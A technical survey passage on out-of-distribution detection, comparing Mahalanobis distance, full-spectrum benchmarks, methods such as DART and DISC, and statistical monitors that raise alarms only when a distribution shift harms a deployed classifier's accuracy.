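A combined score depends on the quality of the distances that go into it, and Mahalanobis distance is much more reliable in some feature spaces than in others. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) measured it in the features of 12 transformers fine-tuned on ImageNet. Average FPR95 over five OOD sets ranged from 25.3% to 45.7% across the models. Models with higher classification accuracy were not reliably better at detection.

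This is partly because the distance gives the most weight to directions in which the training features vary least. In one transformer, most of the detection performance came from those directions, but in others a few high-variance directions were enough for detection.

Janiak and colleagues looked for properties of the ID features that would predict how well the distance works. One is the local intrinsic dimension $m$, which estimates how many directions the features vary in within a small neighbourhood. With $r_j$ the distance to the $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate for a single image is

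$$m_k = -\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\right]^{-1}$$

The other is the slope $s$ of a line fitted to the logarithms of the within-class variances, sorted from largest to smallest. A steep slope means that some directions have far less variance than others. Across models, a lower $m|s|$ correlated with better detection.

They also used this product to tune the features. Dividing each vector $z$ by $\lVert z\rVert^\beta$ leaves it unchanged when $\beta = 0$ and gives it length 1 when $\beta = 1$, as in Mahalanobis++. They computed $m|s|$ for a range of $\beta$ values and chose the $\beta$ at the curve's most pronounced turning point. Average FPR95 was 37.2% for the original features, 36.0% for vectors of length 1, and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$. These gains are small compared with the 20-point gap between models.

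The selection rule is also hard to justify from the comparison between models. Lower values of $m|s|$ were better in that comparison, but within a single model the rule often picks the $\beta$ that makes $m|s|$ largest. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern across models need not hold within one.

The geometry of the features changes with depth too, as work on neural collapse and the tunnel effect showed, so Mahalanobis distance is probably more reliable at some layers than at others. Standardising the layer scores doesn't correct for this, because it gives every layer the same spread on ID inputs, including layers where OOD inputs hardly raise the distance.

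## Known classes in bad conditions mixed with new classes

A classifier of buses and cars that operates in fog will mostly receive images of foggy buses and cars, and occasionally a bicycle. It should label the buses and cars and reject the bicycle. A score that rises equally for both kinds of shift can't separate them, as in the four-layer example, where every rule gave a sensor change and a new class the same value. Standard benchmarks don't reveal this problem because their ID test images all look like the training data.

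### Full-spectrum evaluation

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag a known class seen in bad conditions, such as a bus in fog. According to *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), some studies count all covariate-shifted images of known classes as ID, others count them all as OOD, and more recent ones divide them between the two using their own definitions. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compares detectors by how well they flag covariate-shifted images, whereas full-spectrum evaluation counts flagging them as an error.

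*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) divides test images into four groups: ordinary in-distribution (ID), covariate-shifted ID, near-out-of-distribution (near-OOD) and far-OOD. A detector should accept the first two and flag the others. In one of the paper's benchmarks, the classifier learns handwritten digits, so SVHN's house numbers count as known classes, although they are far-OOD for a CIFAR-10 classifier. In another, the classifier learns to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, and X-rays from two other sources are the covariate-shifted ID images.

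In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues apply the idea to ImageNet by adding corrupted images (ImageNet-C), artistic renditions (ImageNet-R) and newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) to the ID test set. They count these images as ID because a blurry photo of a dog, for example, still shows a known class. The OOD images stay the same, so any fall in AUROC comes from the added images of known classes.

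A weakness of this convention is that it counts a shifted image as acceptable even if the classifier mislabels it. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) reports that a classifier with 200 ImageNet classes is 94.04% accurate on ordinary images, 76.20% on corrupted ones and only 44.84% on artistic renditions. Full-spectrum evaluation penalises a detector for flagging a rendition that the classifier gets wrong, even though the flag could prevent an error. A poor result therefore shows that a detector responds to appearance, but not that its flags are useless.

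### How much detectors lose

In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Guglielmo and Masana (2026) tested about twenty detectors on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with and without the covariate-shifted images. The table gives the average AUROC over five OOD sets for six of the detectors. GradNorm scores an image by the size of the network's gradients.

| Detector | Standard | Full-spectrum | Implied for shifted known images alone |
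|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 81.55% | 67.71% | 55% |
| Energy | 84.03% | 66.67% | 51% |
| ViM | 84.44% | 69.06% | 55% |
| Mahalanobis | 66.72% | 58.62% | 51% |
| Nearest neighbour | 82.55% | 66.34% | 52% |
| GradNorm | 83.34% | 75.17% | 68% |

The last column is a calculation. AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so the full-spectrum figure is a weighted average of the AUROC against ordinary ID images and the AUROC against shifted ones. With the benchmark's usual 45,000 ordinary and 50,000 shifted images,

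$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{full} = \frac{45}{95}\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{ordinary} + \frac{50}{95}\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{shifted}$$

and solving for the last term gives the column. Five of the six detectors are close to chance at telling a new class from a known class in changed conditions. The full-spectrum figures look better than that only because nearly half of the ID images are still ordinary.

The average covers large differences between OOD sets. For nearest-neighbour distance, AUROC on close-ups of textures fell only from 97.09% to 90.29%, presumably because textures look stranger than most shifted photographs of known objects. On SSB-hard, a set of new classes that closely resemble ImageNet's, it fell from 62.57% to 43.78%. The implied AUROC for shifted images alone is about 27%, close to what Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky measured when they compared ImageNet-OOD with sketches.

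The ranking of detectors also changed. Energy scored 2.5 points higher than the highest class probability in the standard test but 1 point lower in the full-spectrum test. GradNorm, which was unremarkable in the standard test, was the best of the six in the full-spectrum test.

Transformers lose about as much. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* reports that performance with the energy score fell from 81.98% to 67.50% for a transformer trained on class labels, and from 80.57% to 66.54% for DINOv2 with a classifier added. The paper's own method separates an image into objects, classifies each one, and checks whether that combination of classes occurred in the training data. Its losses were slightly smaller but still large, from 86.04% to 73.21% on the first network and from 87.75% to 77.40% on the second.

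The losses were smaller on ImageNet-FS-X, the benchmark that shifts both known and new classes. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* tested nine CLIP-based detectors, and adding the shifted images lowered each one's score by 3.7 to 7.3 points. The ranking hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.90). The losses may be smaller because the new classes have the same styles as the known ones, so an unusual style no longer makes an image of a known class look more suspicious than one of a new class. However, the detectors and classes also differ from those in the other tests.

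The same benchmark includes two datasets with naturally occurring shifts. In the wildlife camera photographs, known species also appear at new camera locations, and AUROC ranged from 57.6% to 78.7%. In the satellite images, known types of building and land use also appear in different years, and no detector's AUROC exceeded 56.4%. Poor recognition probably contributes to the low scores, since CLIP without further training labelled only 20% to 23% of the satellite images correctly. But training on a few labelled wildlife photographs considerably raised some detectors' classification accuracy, and none of those detectors became the best at detection.

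### One threshold for three groups

An invented example shows why adjusting the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a detector's scores follow Gaussian distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for clear images of known classes, 2 for foggy images of known classes and 1.5 for new classes. A threshold of 1.645 accepts 95% of the clear images. The table shows the share of each group that the detector flags.

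| Threshold | Known, clear | Known, foggy | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.645 | 5% | 64% | 44% |
| 3.645 | 0.01% | 5% | 1.6% |

At the usual threshold, the detector flags most of the foggy buses and misses more than half of the bicycles. If the threshold is raised until the detector flags only 5% of the foggy buses, it detects almost no bicycles. No threshold in between works either, because foggy images have a higher mean score than new classes, and the detector always flags a larger share of them.

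This detector would look fairly good on a standard benchmark, where its AUROC for separating new classes from clear images of known classes is 86%. The AUROC drops to 36% when the known-class images are foggy, and to 61% when they are an equal mix of clear and foggy.

Real scores can overlap in a similar way. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) plots energy scores for ordinary ID images, shifted ID images and new classes. The scores for shifted images overlapped heavily with those for new classes, and replacing the classifier with CLIP did not remove the overlap.

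Now add a score that mostly ignores fog, with a mean of 0 for clear images, 0.3 for foggy ones and 3 for new classes. With a threshold of 1.645, it flags 9% of foggy images and 91% of new classes. The original score is still useful, because a high value on it and a low value on the new one suggests fog. If the two scores vary independently within each group, the outcomes are:

| Group | Both scores low | Only the original score high | Fog-resistant score high |
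|---|---|---|---|
| Known, clear | 90% | 5% | 5% |
| Known, foggy | 33% | 58% | 9% |
| New classes | 5% | 4% | 91% |

A system could label images in the first column as usual, label those in the second with a warning, and send those in the third to a person. The difficult part is finding a score that responds to bicycles but not to fog.

### Subtracting an early layer's score

Yang and colleagues try to construct such a score from both ends of the network. They assume that the final features $x$ combine a semantic part $x_s$ and a non-semantic part $x_n$, and that the two are independent, so that $p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$. Dividing by $p(x_n)$ then removes the style:

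$$\mathrm{SEM}(x) = \log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

The SEM method estimates $p(x)$ from the final features and $p(x_n)$ from the first convolutional layer, using the mean and standard deviation of each channel over the image. For each, it reduces the number of dimensions and fits a Gaussian mixture to the training images. It also fine-tunes the network to make the first-layer statistics of training images more compact. A low SEM score suggests a new class.

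This makes direct use of the common view about layers. Instead of adding an early layer's score to a late one's, it subtracts the part that the early layer can explain. With invented log probabilities, it works like this:

| Image | Final layer | First layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus, clear | −10 | −5 | −5 |
| Bus, fog | −16 | −11 | −5 |
| Bicycle, clear | −16 | −5 | −11 |
| Bicycle, fog | −22 | −11 | −11 |

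The final layer alone can't separate the foggy bus from the clear-day bicycle, but the difference separates them perfectly.

Subtraction works here because fog lowers both layers' values by the same amount. If training had made the final layer ignore fog, the foggy bicycle would have −16 at the final layer and −11 at the first. The difference would be −5, the same as for a clear-day bus, so the detector would accept the bicycle. Subtraction therefore overcorrects when the late layer already ignores style, as in the classifiers trained on a single kind of image. Yang and colleagues report that SEM clearly outperformed earlier detectors on their three benchmarks, but the right amount to subtract probably depends on the network and the kind of shift.

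### DART's moving prototypes

DART, a detector published in March 2026 in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, assumes that fog affects every image arriving at a given time, and compares those images with each other instead of trying to separate style from meaning. It needs no training data at test time and doesn't change the network's weights.

At each of several layers, DART keeps two prototypes, which are average feature vectors for images it believes to show known and new classes. Test images arrive in batches without labels, and the method works as follows:

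1. For the first batch, compute each image's highest class probability. Split the images into two groups with Otsu's method, which picks the threshold that puts the groups' averages as far apart as possible, allowing for their sizes. The average features of the confident group become the known prototype $p_I$, and those of the other group become the new prototype $p_O$.
2. For each image in the next batch, measure the Euclidean distances $d_I$ and $d_O$ from its features to the two prototypes, and compute the relative distance score

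$$\mathrm{RDS} = 1 - \frac{d_I}{d_I + d_O}$$

which is 1 at the known prototype and 0 at the new one.

3. Split the batch again with Otsu's method, this time using the relative distance score. The result is a set of pseudo-labels, which are guesses that the method treats as labels.
4. Discard images unusually far from their assigned prototype, average the rest of each group, and move each prototype part of the way towards its group's new average.
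5. Every few batches, check whether the prototypes have swapped places. DART calculates another known prototype from the highest class probabilities. If $p_I$ is more than twice as far from it as $p_O$ is, and also points in a less similar direction, DART swaps the two.
6. Average the relative distance scores over the layers to get the final score.

Comparing two distances can cancel the effect of fog. In a hypothetical layer with two channels, clear images of known classes lie at (0, 0) and clear images of new classes at (3, 0). Fog adds 4 to the second channel.

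| Image | Features | Distance from clear known images | RDS, prototypes from clear images | RDS, prototypes after moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, clear | (0, 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| New, clear | (3, 0) | 3 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Known, foggy | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| New, foggy | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.44 | 0.00 |

The ordinary distance ranks a foggy bus as more unusual than a clear-day bicycle. The relative distance score puts both known images above 0.5 and both new ones below it, even before the prototypes have moved. The reason is that

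$$d_I^2 - d_O^2 = 2\,z\cdot(p_O - p_I) + \lVert p_I\rVert^2 - \lVert p_O\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the image's feature vector. A shift at right angles to the line between the prototypes doesn't change this difference, so every image stays closer to the same prototype. If the fog also moves features along that line, the prototypes have to follow it, which is what step 4 is for.

### Fifteen corruptions

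The main experiments applied 15 kinds of corruption, at the highest severity, to both the known and new classes. The known classes came from ImageNet or CIFAR-100, and each was paired with five datasets of new classes. The table gives average AUROC on ImageNet with RegNetY-16GF, a large convolutional network.

| Detector | Uses training features | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
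| Highest class probability | No | 86.94% | 72.81% |
| ODIN | No | 81.86% | 80.01% |
| Nearest neighbour | Yes | 75.87% | 37.77% |
| Mahalanobis, penultimate layer | Yes | 80.57% | 26.25% |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | Yes | 86.86% | 36.38% |
| Mahalanobis, features rescaled to length 1 | Yes | 90.48% | 61.96% |
| DART | No | 96.13% | 89.05% |

Under corruption, most detectors based on distance from the training data performed at chance or well below it. Computing Mahalanobis distance over more layers didn't prevent this, though rescaling the features helped. DART's AUROC was 9 points higher than ODIN's, the next best. With CLIP as the network, DART reached 96.30%, compared with 84.18% for the best of four detectors designed for such models.

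On CIFAR-100, the AUROC of the highest class probability, nearest-neighbour distance and both versions of the original Mahalanobis distance fell to between 59% and 65%. DART reached 77.69%, but OODD, a detector that stores features of unusual test images and compares them with stored training features, reached 83.56%. Dropping the training data is therefore not always an advantage.

Corruption alone does not easily explain an AUROC of 26%. If the same noise affected all images equally, known and new classes would probably become hard to tell apart, and the AUROC would be near 50%. Instead, the known classes looked more unusual than the new ones. Detection was also surprisingly easy in some heavily corrupted streams. In a test with a ResNet-50, ODIN's AUROC was 77.72% when each batch combined clean and noisy images, but 97.39% when each batch combined images with snow and JPEG compression.

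One possible explanation is that the corruption looked different in the two sets of images. For example, if one set had larger images when the corruption was applied, the same noise would have a different grain after resizing. A detector could then separate the datasets by grain, much as the simple pixel score did with badly resized photographs. This is only a suspicion, but worth checking before taking DART's AUROC on ImageNet as a measure of how well it recognises new classes.

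### Noise, blur and the choice of layer

DART averages over layers because noise harms detection more at deep layers and blur harms it more at early ones. With CIFAR-100 as ID and LSUN's scenes as OOD, a single layer sometimes beat the average. For example, the third block did so under Gaussian noise. But every single-layer version failed badly on some other corruption.

An early layer can be a good place both to detect noise and to detect new classes in noisy images. If noise moves known and new classes by about the same amount at an early layer, the relative distance cancels the movement and leaves the difference between the classes. Blur removes the fine detail that early filters respond to, so there may be less difference left to measure there. (The early layers may also be responding to the resizing of the LSUN images, which has misled detectors before.)

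The relative distance scores all lie between 0 and 1, so DART averages them without standardising them first.

### DART's assumptions

The method assumes that each batch contains both known and new classes, and that both undergo the same change in conditions. The first assumption is necessary because Otsu's method always splits a batch into two groups. If a batch contained only known classes, such as buses and cars, and half the images were foggy, the split could fall between foggy and clear images, and the foggy group would start being treated as new.

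Most of the experiments used equal numbers of known and new images. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* reports that severely unbalanced batches can destabilise the prototypes, but that tracking is reliable with as few as 1% new images once the prototypes have been well initialised. A camera on a quiet road may never record enough bicycles to initialise the prototypes well.

*Tracking the Discriminative Axis* also tested mixtures that relax the assumptions. When each batch mixed all 15 corruptions, AUROC was still 92.70%. When batches contained new images from two datasets, AUROC was between 91% and 95%, but with all five datasets it fell to 68.08%, perhaps because a single prototype can't represent such varied images. These tests applied corruptions to known and new images alike, so they don't cover the harder case in which fog affects only the known classes, such as a clear image of a bicycle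 (a new class) among foggy images of buses (a known class).

With CIFAR-100 as ID and iSUN as OOD, shot noise (random sensor variation in low light) reversed DART's prototypes. DART checks for this and recovered by swapping them back, while a version without the check failed. But the check relies on the classifier's confidence, which had an AUROC of only 61.62% on corrupted images with this ID dataset, so it could fail in the conditions where DART most needs it.

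Even when DART works, it only separates known classes from new ones. It doesn't detect changes in conditions, so it would miss fog as long as the relative distances stayed the same.

### Naming the kind of shift

Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, try to identify the kind of shift directly. They argue that the right response depends on it, since a noisy image might need cleaning while images of a new class might be worth collecting for retraining. Their method, DISC, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images. It works as follows:

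1. Add random noise to the image at several levels.
2. At each level, have the diffusion model estimate the original image.
3. Compare the noisy image with the estimate in several ways, including differences in pixels, local structure, texture, frequency content and the features of another network.
4. Put all the results into one long vector.

With $x_\sigma$ the image at noise level $\sigma$, $D_\sigma$ the model's estimate and $d^{(m)}$ one of $M$ comparisons, the entries of the vector are

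$$\phi_\sigma^{(m)}(x) = d^{(m)}\big(x_\sigma,\,D_\sigma(x_\sigma)\big)$$

Noise levels play a similar role to layers. A little noise hides only fine detail, so the comparison mostly tests that detail, while heavy noise leaves only the broad structure. DISC keeps the results for each noise level separate instead of adding them up.

Jaziri and colleagues support this design with a proof that two different OOD distributions can produce the same distribution of any single score, provided that different inputs can share a score. In the fog example, a score of 1.8 could come from either a foggy bus or a bicycle. But the same reasoning applies to a vector of many scores if different images can produce the same vector, so the proof doesn't show that using several scores will succeed.

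The experiments provide better evidence. Each ID dataset had five OOD sets, and the task was to identify which of the five an image came from. The table gives the accuracy of a clustering method that grouped the images without labels and of a small network trained on labelled examples. Random guessing would get about 20%.

| Scores used | CIFAR-10, clustering | CIFAR-10, labelled examples | ImageNet, clustering | ImageNet, labelled examples |
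|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis alone | 49.4% | 49.6% | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| All the ordinary detectors together | 49.1% | 70.8% | 23.4% | 33.7% |
| DISC | 51.2% | 71.3% | 47.8% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, combining ordinary detectors did almost as well as DISC when labelled examples were available, so most of the gain came from keeping several scores. On ImageNet, DISC did much better than the combination. For ordinary detection, DISC had a higher AUROC than Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet (74.0% compared with 64.0%) but a slightly lower one on CIFAR-10 (82.6% compared with 84.2%).

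These accuracies measure how well DISC tells individual datasets and alterations apart, not how well it distinguishes covariate from semantic shift. For CIFAR-10, the "types" were adversarial images, horizontally flipped images, images with 20% of their pixels blacked out, butterflies and handwritten digits. Telling butterflies from digits counts as a success, though both are new classes. The more accurate version of DISC also needs labelled examples of each type in advance, which a deployed system won't have for a shift nobody anticipated.

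DISC is slower than an ordinary detector because it runs the diffusion model at many noise levels. A vector of distances from an existing classifier's layers would take less compute, and could in principle distinguish fog from a bicycle by detecting fog at an early layer and the bicycle at a late one. Jaziri and colleagues don't include such a vector in their main comparison.

### Training on outliers

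Another approach is to change the classifier. Outlier exposure trains it on examples of unfamiliar images, with instructions to be uncertain about them. Write $f(x)$ for the classifier's output, $\ell$ for the usual classification loss and $u$ for a target that gives every class the same probability. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{in}}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'),u)\big]$$

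A bus-and-car classifier would learn to give a bicycle or a tree a 50% probability of being a bus. The constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of this goal relative to classifying buses and cars correctly.

Li and colleagues trained two ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, one normally and one with outlier exposure, using downsized ImageNet photographs as the outliers. Outlier exposure improved detection on most sets of new classes, though not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. But it reduced accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10% across the datasets they tested. That would be a bad tradeoff for a system used where fog is much more common than new kinds of vehicles.

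Li and colleagues attribute the loss to training the network to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images. A foggy image of a bus may share features with some of the outliers, which would make the classifier less confident that it shows a bus. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell, so outlier exposure may have weakened the classifier in general, not only under covariate shift. The experiment used only one architecture and one source of outliers. Outliers chosen to exclude anything resembling the known classes might do less harm.

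They conclude that developers have to choose between handling a shift and detecting it. Convolutional networks and data augmentation are partly meant to keep predictions the same when an image's appearance changes, so using those predictions to detect such changes conflicts with that purpose. That is a good reason not to use a classifier's confidence to detect fog, but it doesn't rule out classifying foggy buses correctly while rejecting bicycles. Zhang and colleagues found that data augmentation improved the detection of new classes in both standard and full-spectrum tests, so some changes to training can help with both.

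## Monitors that raise an alarm only for harmful shift

Someone who runs a deployed model often cares less about the kind of shift than about whether it is harmful, meaning that it raises the model's error beyond a stated tolerance. For example, fog is the same kind of shift whether the classifier still labels foggy buses correctly or now labels them as cars, but an alarm is useful only in the second case.

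Covariate shift can be harmful or harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, added three levels of fog to CIFAR-10 images. Their classifier returned a set of candidate labels, tuned to miss the right label at most 10% of the time. When they tolerated a rise of up to five percentage points in the miss rate, only the heaviest fog was consistently harmful. Among three corruptions of handwritten digits (blur, zigzag lines and moving the digit), only moving the digit was consistently harmful, though it probably bothers human readers least.

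The damage from a new class depends on how often it appears. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of buses and cars and, inevitably, every bicycle. If bicycles make up a share $\pi$ of the images, its error is

$$0.05(1-\pi) + \pi = 0.05 + 0.95\pi$$

With a tolerance of five points, the shift becomes harmful once bicycles exceed 5.3% of the images. If the system hands half of the bicycles to a person, and those no longer count as errors, the limit rises to 11.1%.

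### Rejecting whatever the model gets wrong

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, apply this idea to single images. They propose that a detector should accept an image if the classifier in use labels it correctly, and reject it otherwise. A foggy bus may be acceptable for one classifier and not for another, while a bicycle always counts as an error. This avoids having to decide whether covariate-shifted images in general are ID or OOD.

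The test compared a standard ResNet-50 with a CLIP model of similar design on images of known ImageNet classes. "Accepted" is the share of images whose highest class probability meets a threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images.

| Images | ResNet-50, correct | ResNet-50, accepted | CLIP, correct | CLIP, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 72.4% | 93.9% | 59.5% | 95.4% |
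| Sketches | 24.1% | 65.7% | 35.5% | 78.4% |
| Artistic renditions | 36.2% | 71.6% | 60.6% | 92.3% |
| Hard photographs (ImageNet-A) | 0.0% | 81.5% | 22.8% | 89.5% |

Rejecting every sketch would discard ResNet-50's correct answers, but the detector accepts many sketches that ResNet-50 mislabels. It accepts 65.7% of all the sketches, while ResNet-50 labels only 24.1% of all the sketches correctly, so at least 41.6% are both accepted and mislabelled. ImageNet-A is an extreme case because it consists of photographs that a classifier had confidently got wrong.

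Of the five detectors Averly and Chao tested, the highest class probability was generally best at separating correct from incorrect predictions on known classes. No detector was consistently best at rejecting new classes. Averly and Chao also suggest setting the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified ordinary images, instead of 95% of all ordinary images. This higher threshold made all five detectors reject more new-class images.

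One objection is that finding new classes is a separate goal because, as Jaziri and colleagues argued, new classes and noisy images call for different responses. A better classifier would also recognise a bus that the current one can't, but not a bicycle, which belongs to a new class. Averly and Chao's results partly support this objection, since the best score for one task wasn't reliably the best for the other. But if the only decision is whether to act on a prediction, it doesn't matter why the prediction is wrong.

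### Malignant and benign shifts

A monitor can also judge a whole stream of inputs, which suits the question of harm better because error rates describe groups of images. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, made an early attempt to separate malignant shifts from benign ones. To detect a shift at all, their best method ran a statistical test on each of the classifier's output probabilities, comparing new images with ordinary ones. To judge whether the shift was malignant, they did the following:

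1. Train a second classifier to tell ordinary images from new ones.
2. Pick the images that it most confidently identifies as new.
3. Have someone label these images, and check how many of them the original classifier gets right.

One of their datasets contains photographs of 100 objects on a turntable. The training photographs covered angles from 0 to 175 degrees, and the test photographs covered the rest. The tests detected the change, but it didn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. The tests also found a harmless shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, because the sixes slant differently in the two sets.

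This procedure needs labels for only a small share of the images, but those are the most unusual ones, and the classifier's error on them can be a misleading estimate of its overall error. If 10% of the images are foggy and the classifier gets half of those and 5% of the clear ones wrong, its overall error is 9.5%, but its error on the most unusual images could be 50% if they are all foggy. Rabanser and colleagues also designed their tests for a batch of fixed size, whereas an operator would want to check continuously.

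### A test that can run forever

Podkopaev and Ramdas track the error itself. They start with a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1, for example 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The source risk is the classifier's average loss under the original conditions, and the running risk is its average expected loss over everything since deployment:

$$R_S = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big], \qquad R^{(t)} = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X'_i),Y'_i)\big]$$

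A shift is harmful if $R^{(t)}$ ever exceeds $R_S + \varepsilon_{tol}$, where $\varepsilon_{tol}$ is the tolerance. Neither risk is known exactly, so the test works with bounds:

1. From held-out labelled images, compute an upper bound $U_S$ that is at least $R_S$ with probability $1-\delta_S$.
2. As labelled images arrive after deployment, compute a lower bound $L_t$ on the running risk. With probability $1-\delta_T$, this bound must be correct at *every* step.
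3. Raise an alarm the first time that $L_t > U_S + \varepsilon_{tol}$.

If no harmful shift has occurred, the monitor can raise an alarm only if at least one of the two bounds is wrong. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm is therefore at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$, however long it runs. This guarantee holds even if the distribution keeps changing, and it applies to both covariate and semantic shift.

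For a small example, take a classifier that mislabels 60 of 1,000 held-out images, a tolerance of five points, and $\delta_S = \delta_T = 0.025$. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

$$U_S = 0.06 + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.025)}{2\times 1000}} = 0.103$$

so the alarm threshold is 15.3%. Then fog arrives, and the classifier starts mislabelling a quarter of the images. The operator checks after every 100 labelled images. To keep all the checks valid together, check number $k$ gets only a share $6/(\pi^2k^2)$ of $\delta_T$, and these shares add up to 1.

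| Labelled images | Errors | Error rate | Lower bound | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 25% | 10.5% | No |
| 200 | 50 | 25% | 13.2% | No |
| 300 | 75 | 25% | 14.7% | No |
| 400 | 100 | 25% | 15.7% | Yes |

A bound designed for a single check would have crossed the threshold at 200 images, but each repeated check adds a chance of a false alarm. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, checking such a bound repeatedly soon pushed the false-alarm rate above the intended 10%. They use tighter bounds than this example does, so their test needs fewer labels.

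Averaging over the whole deployment can delay an alarm. Suppose the true error is 6% for the first 1,000 images and 25% afterwards. The running risk takes another 357 foggy images to exceed 11%, so the shift doesn't count as harmful until then. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This no longer puts a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but it guarantees a minimum average time before one.

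### The need for labels

The test counts actual errors, so it requires correct labels. For a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days, the labels arrive two weeks late. For a traffic camera, there may never be labels unless someone is paid to add them to the images.

Inputs alone can't replace them. In CIFAR-Flip, for example, renumbering the classes ruins accuracy without changing any image.

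Under covariate shift, the rule that links inputs to labels stays the same, but a model can still become less accurate. In one simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, half the points lie near the centre of a circle and half near its edge, and the label depends only on the distance from the centre. During training, the edge points all come from one arc, so a straight line separates the two groups well. After deployment, the edge points come from the whole circle, and the same line no longer separates the groups well. To detect this failure without labels, a monitor needs some assumption about where the model makes mistakes.

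### Estimated errors in place of true ones

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first model's errors. Its predictions are too poor to use as error rates, so they use labelled data to find a cut-off in predicted error above which most inputs have high true errors. After deployment, they track the share of inputs above the cut-off.

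Suppose the second model flags 10% of inputs before deployment, of which 8 points are truly high-error and 2 are mistakes. If it later flags 20%, the method subtracts the 2 points and concludes that at least 18% are high-error inputs, up from 8%. (The real test also subtracts margins for sampling error.)

The subtraction is valid only if the share of inputs that the second model wrongly flags doesn't grow. Light fog could make many images look difficult while the classifier still labels them correctly. The wrongly flagged share might then rise from 2% to 12%, and the method would raise an alarm even though errors hadn't increased. Amoukou and colleagues argue that the share would grow this much only if a shift were aimed at the rare inputs that look hard but aren't. That seems too optimistic, since a new camera could have the same effect by accident. In their experiments, the assumption held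 only about half the time, though the violations were small, often under one percentage point.

Their largest test on natural shifts used US census data. For each state, they trained a model on 2014 data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and later years. The method caught 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors caught 1%, and 19% of its alarms were false. On image data they tested only a few artificial shifts, such as a growing share of blond men in CelebA, so it's unclear how well the assumption holds for shifts like fog or a new scanner.

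### A few true labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid that assumption by keeping a small supply of true labels. Another model labels the rest, and the true labels correct its bias. With $n$ labelled inputs $x_i$, $N$ unlabelled inputs $\tilde{x}_j$, and $\tilde{y}$ for the other model's labels, the estimated risk is

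$$\hat{R} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}_j),\tilde{y}_j\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big) - \eta\,\ell\big(f(x_i),\tilde{y}_i\big)\Big]$$

where $\eta$ controls how much the estimate relies on the unlabelled inputs. For example, take $\eta = 1$ and suppose the other model's labels imply an error of 12% on the unlabelled images. On the labelled images they imply 14%, but the true error there is 20%. The estimate is 12 + 20 − 14 = 18%.

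The estimate is correct on average however bad the labelling model is, because the two terms that use that model's labels cancel on average. It can therefore be used in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test without weakening the guarantee. A bad labelling model only makes the estimate noisier, and choosing $\eta$ from past data limits this. The labelled inputs must be a random sample of what the system currently receives, so the guarantee no longer holds if the only labels come from customer complaints.

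In one experiment, the noise in CIFAR-10 images slowly increased, and each time step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled images. The true risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and the version that used only true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor that used no labels never raised an alarm. In a second test, a small language model began receiving harder questions at step 200, and its risk crossed the limit at step 280. The alarms came at about steps 500 and 530.

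The extra 15 images per step shortened the delay by only about a fifth on images and an eighth on questions. The labelling model also affected the delay. With adaptive $\eta$, the average alarm on the question task came at step 509 with a weak labeller and at step 450 with GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm in most experiments. Many operators would find that too high, and a stricter limit would delay all the alarms.

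### Disagreement between models

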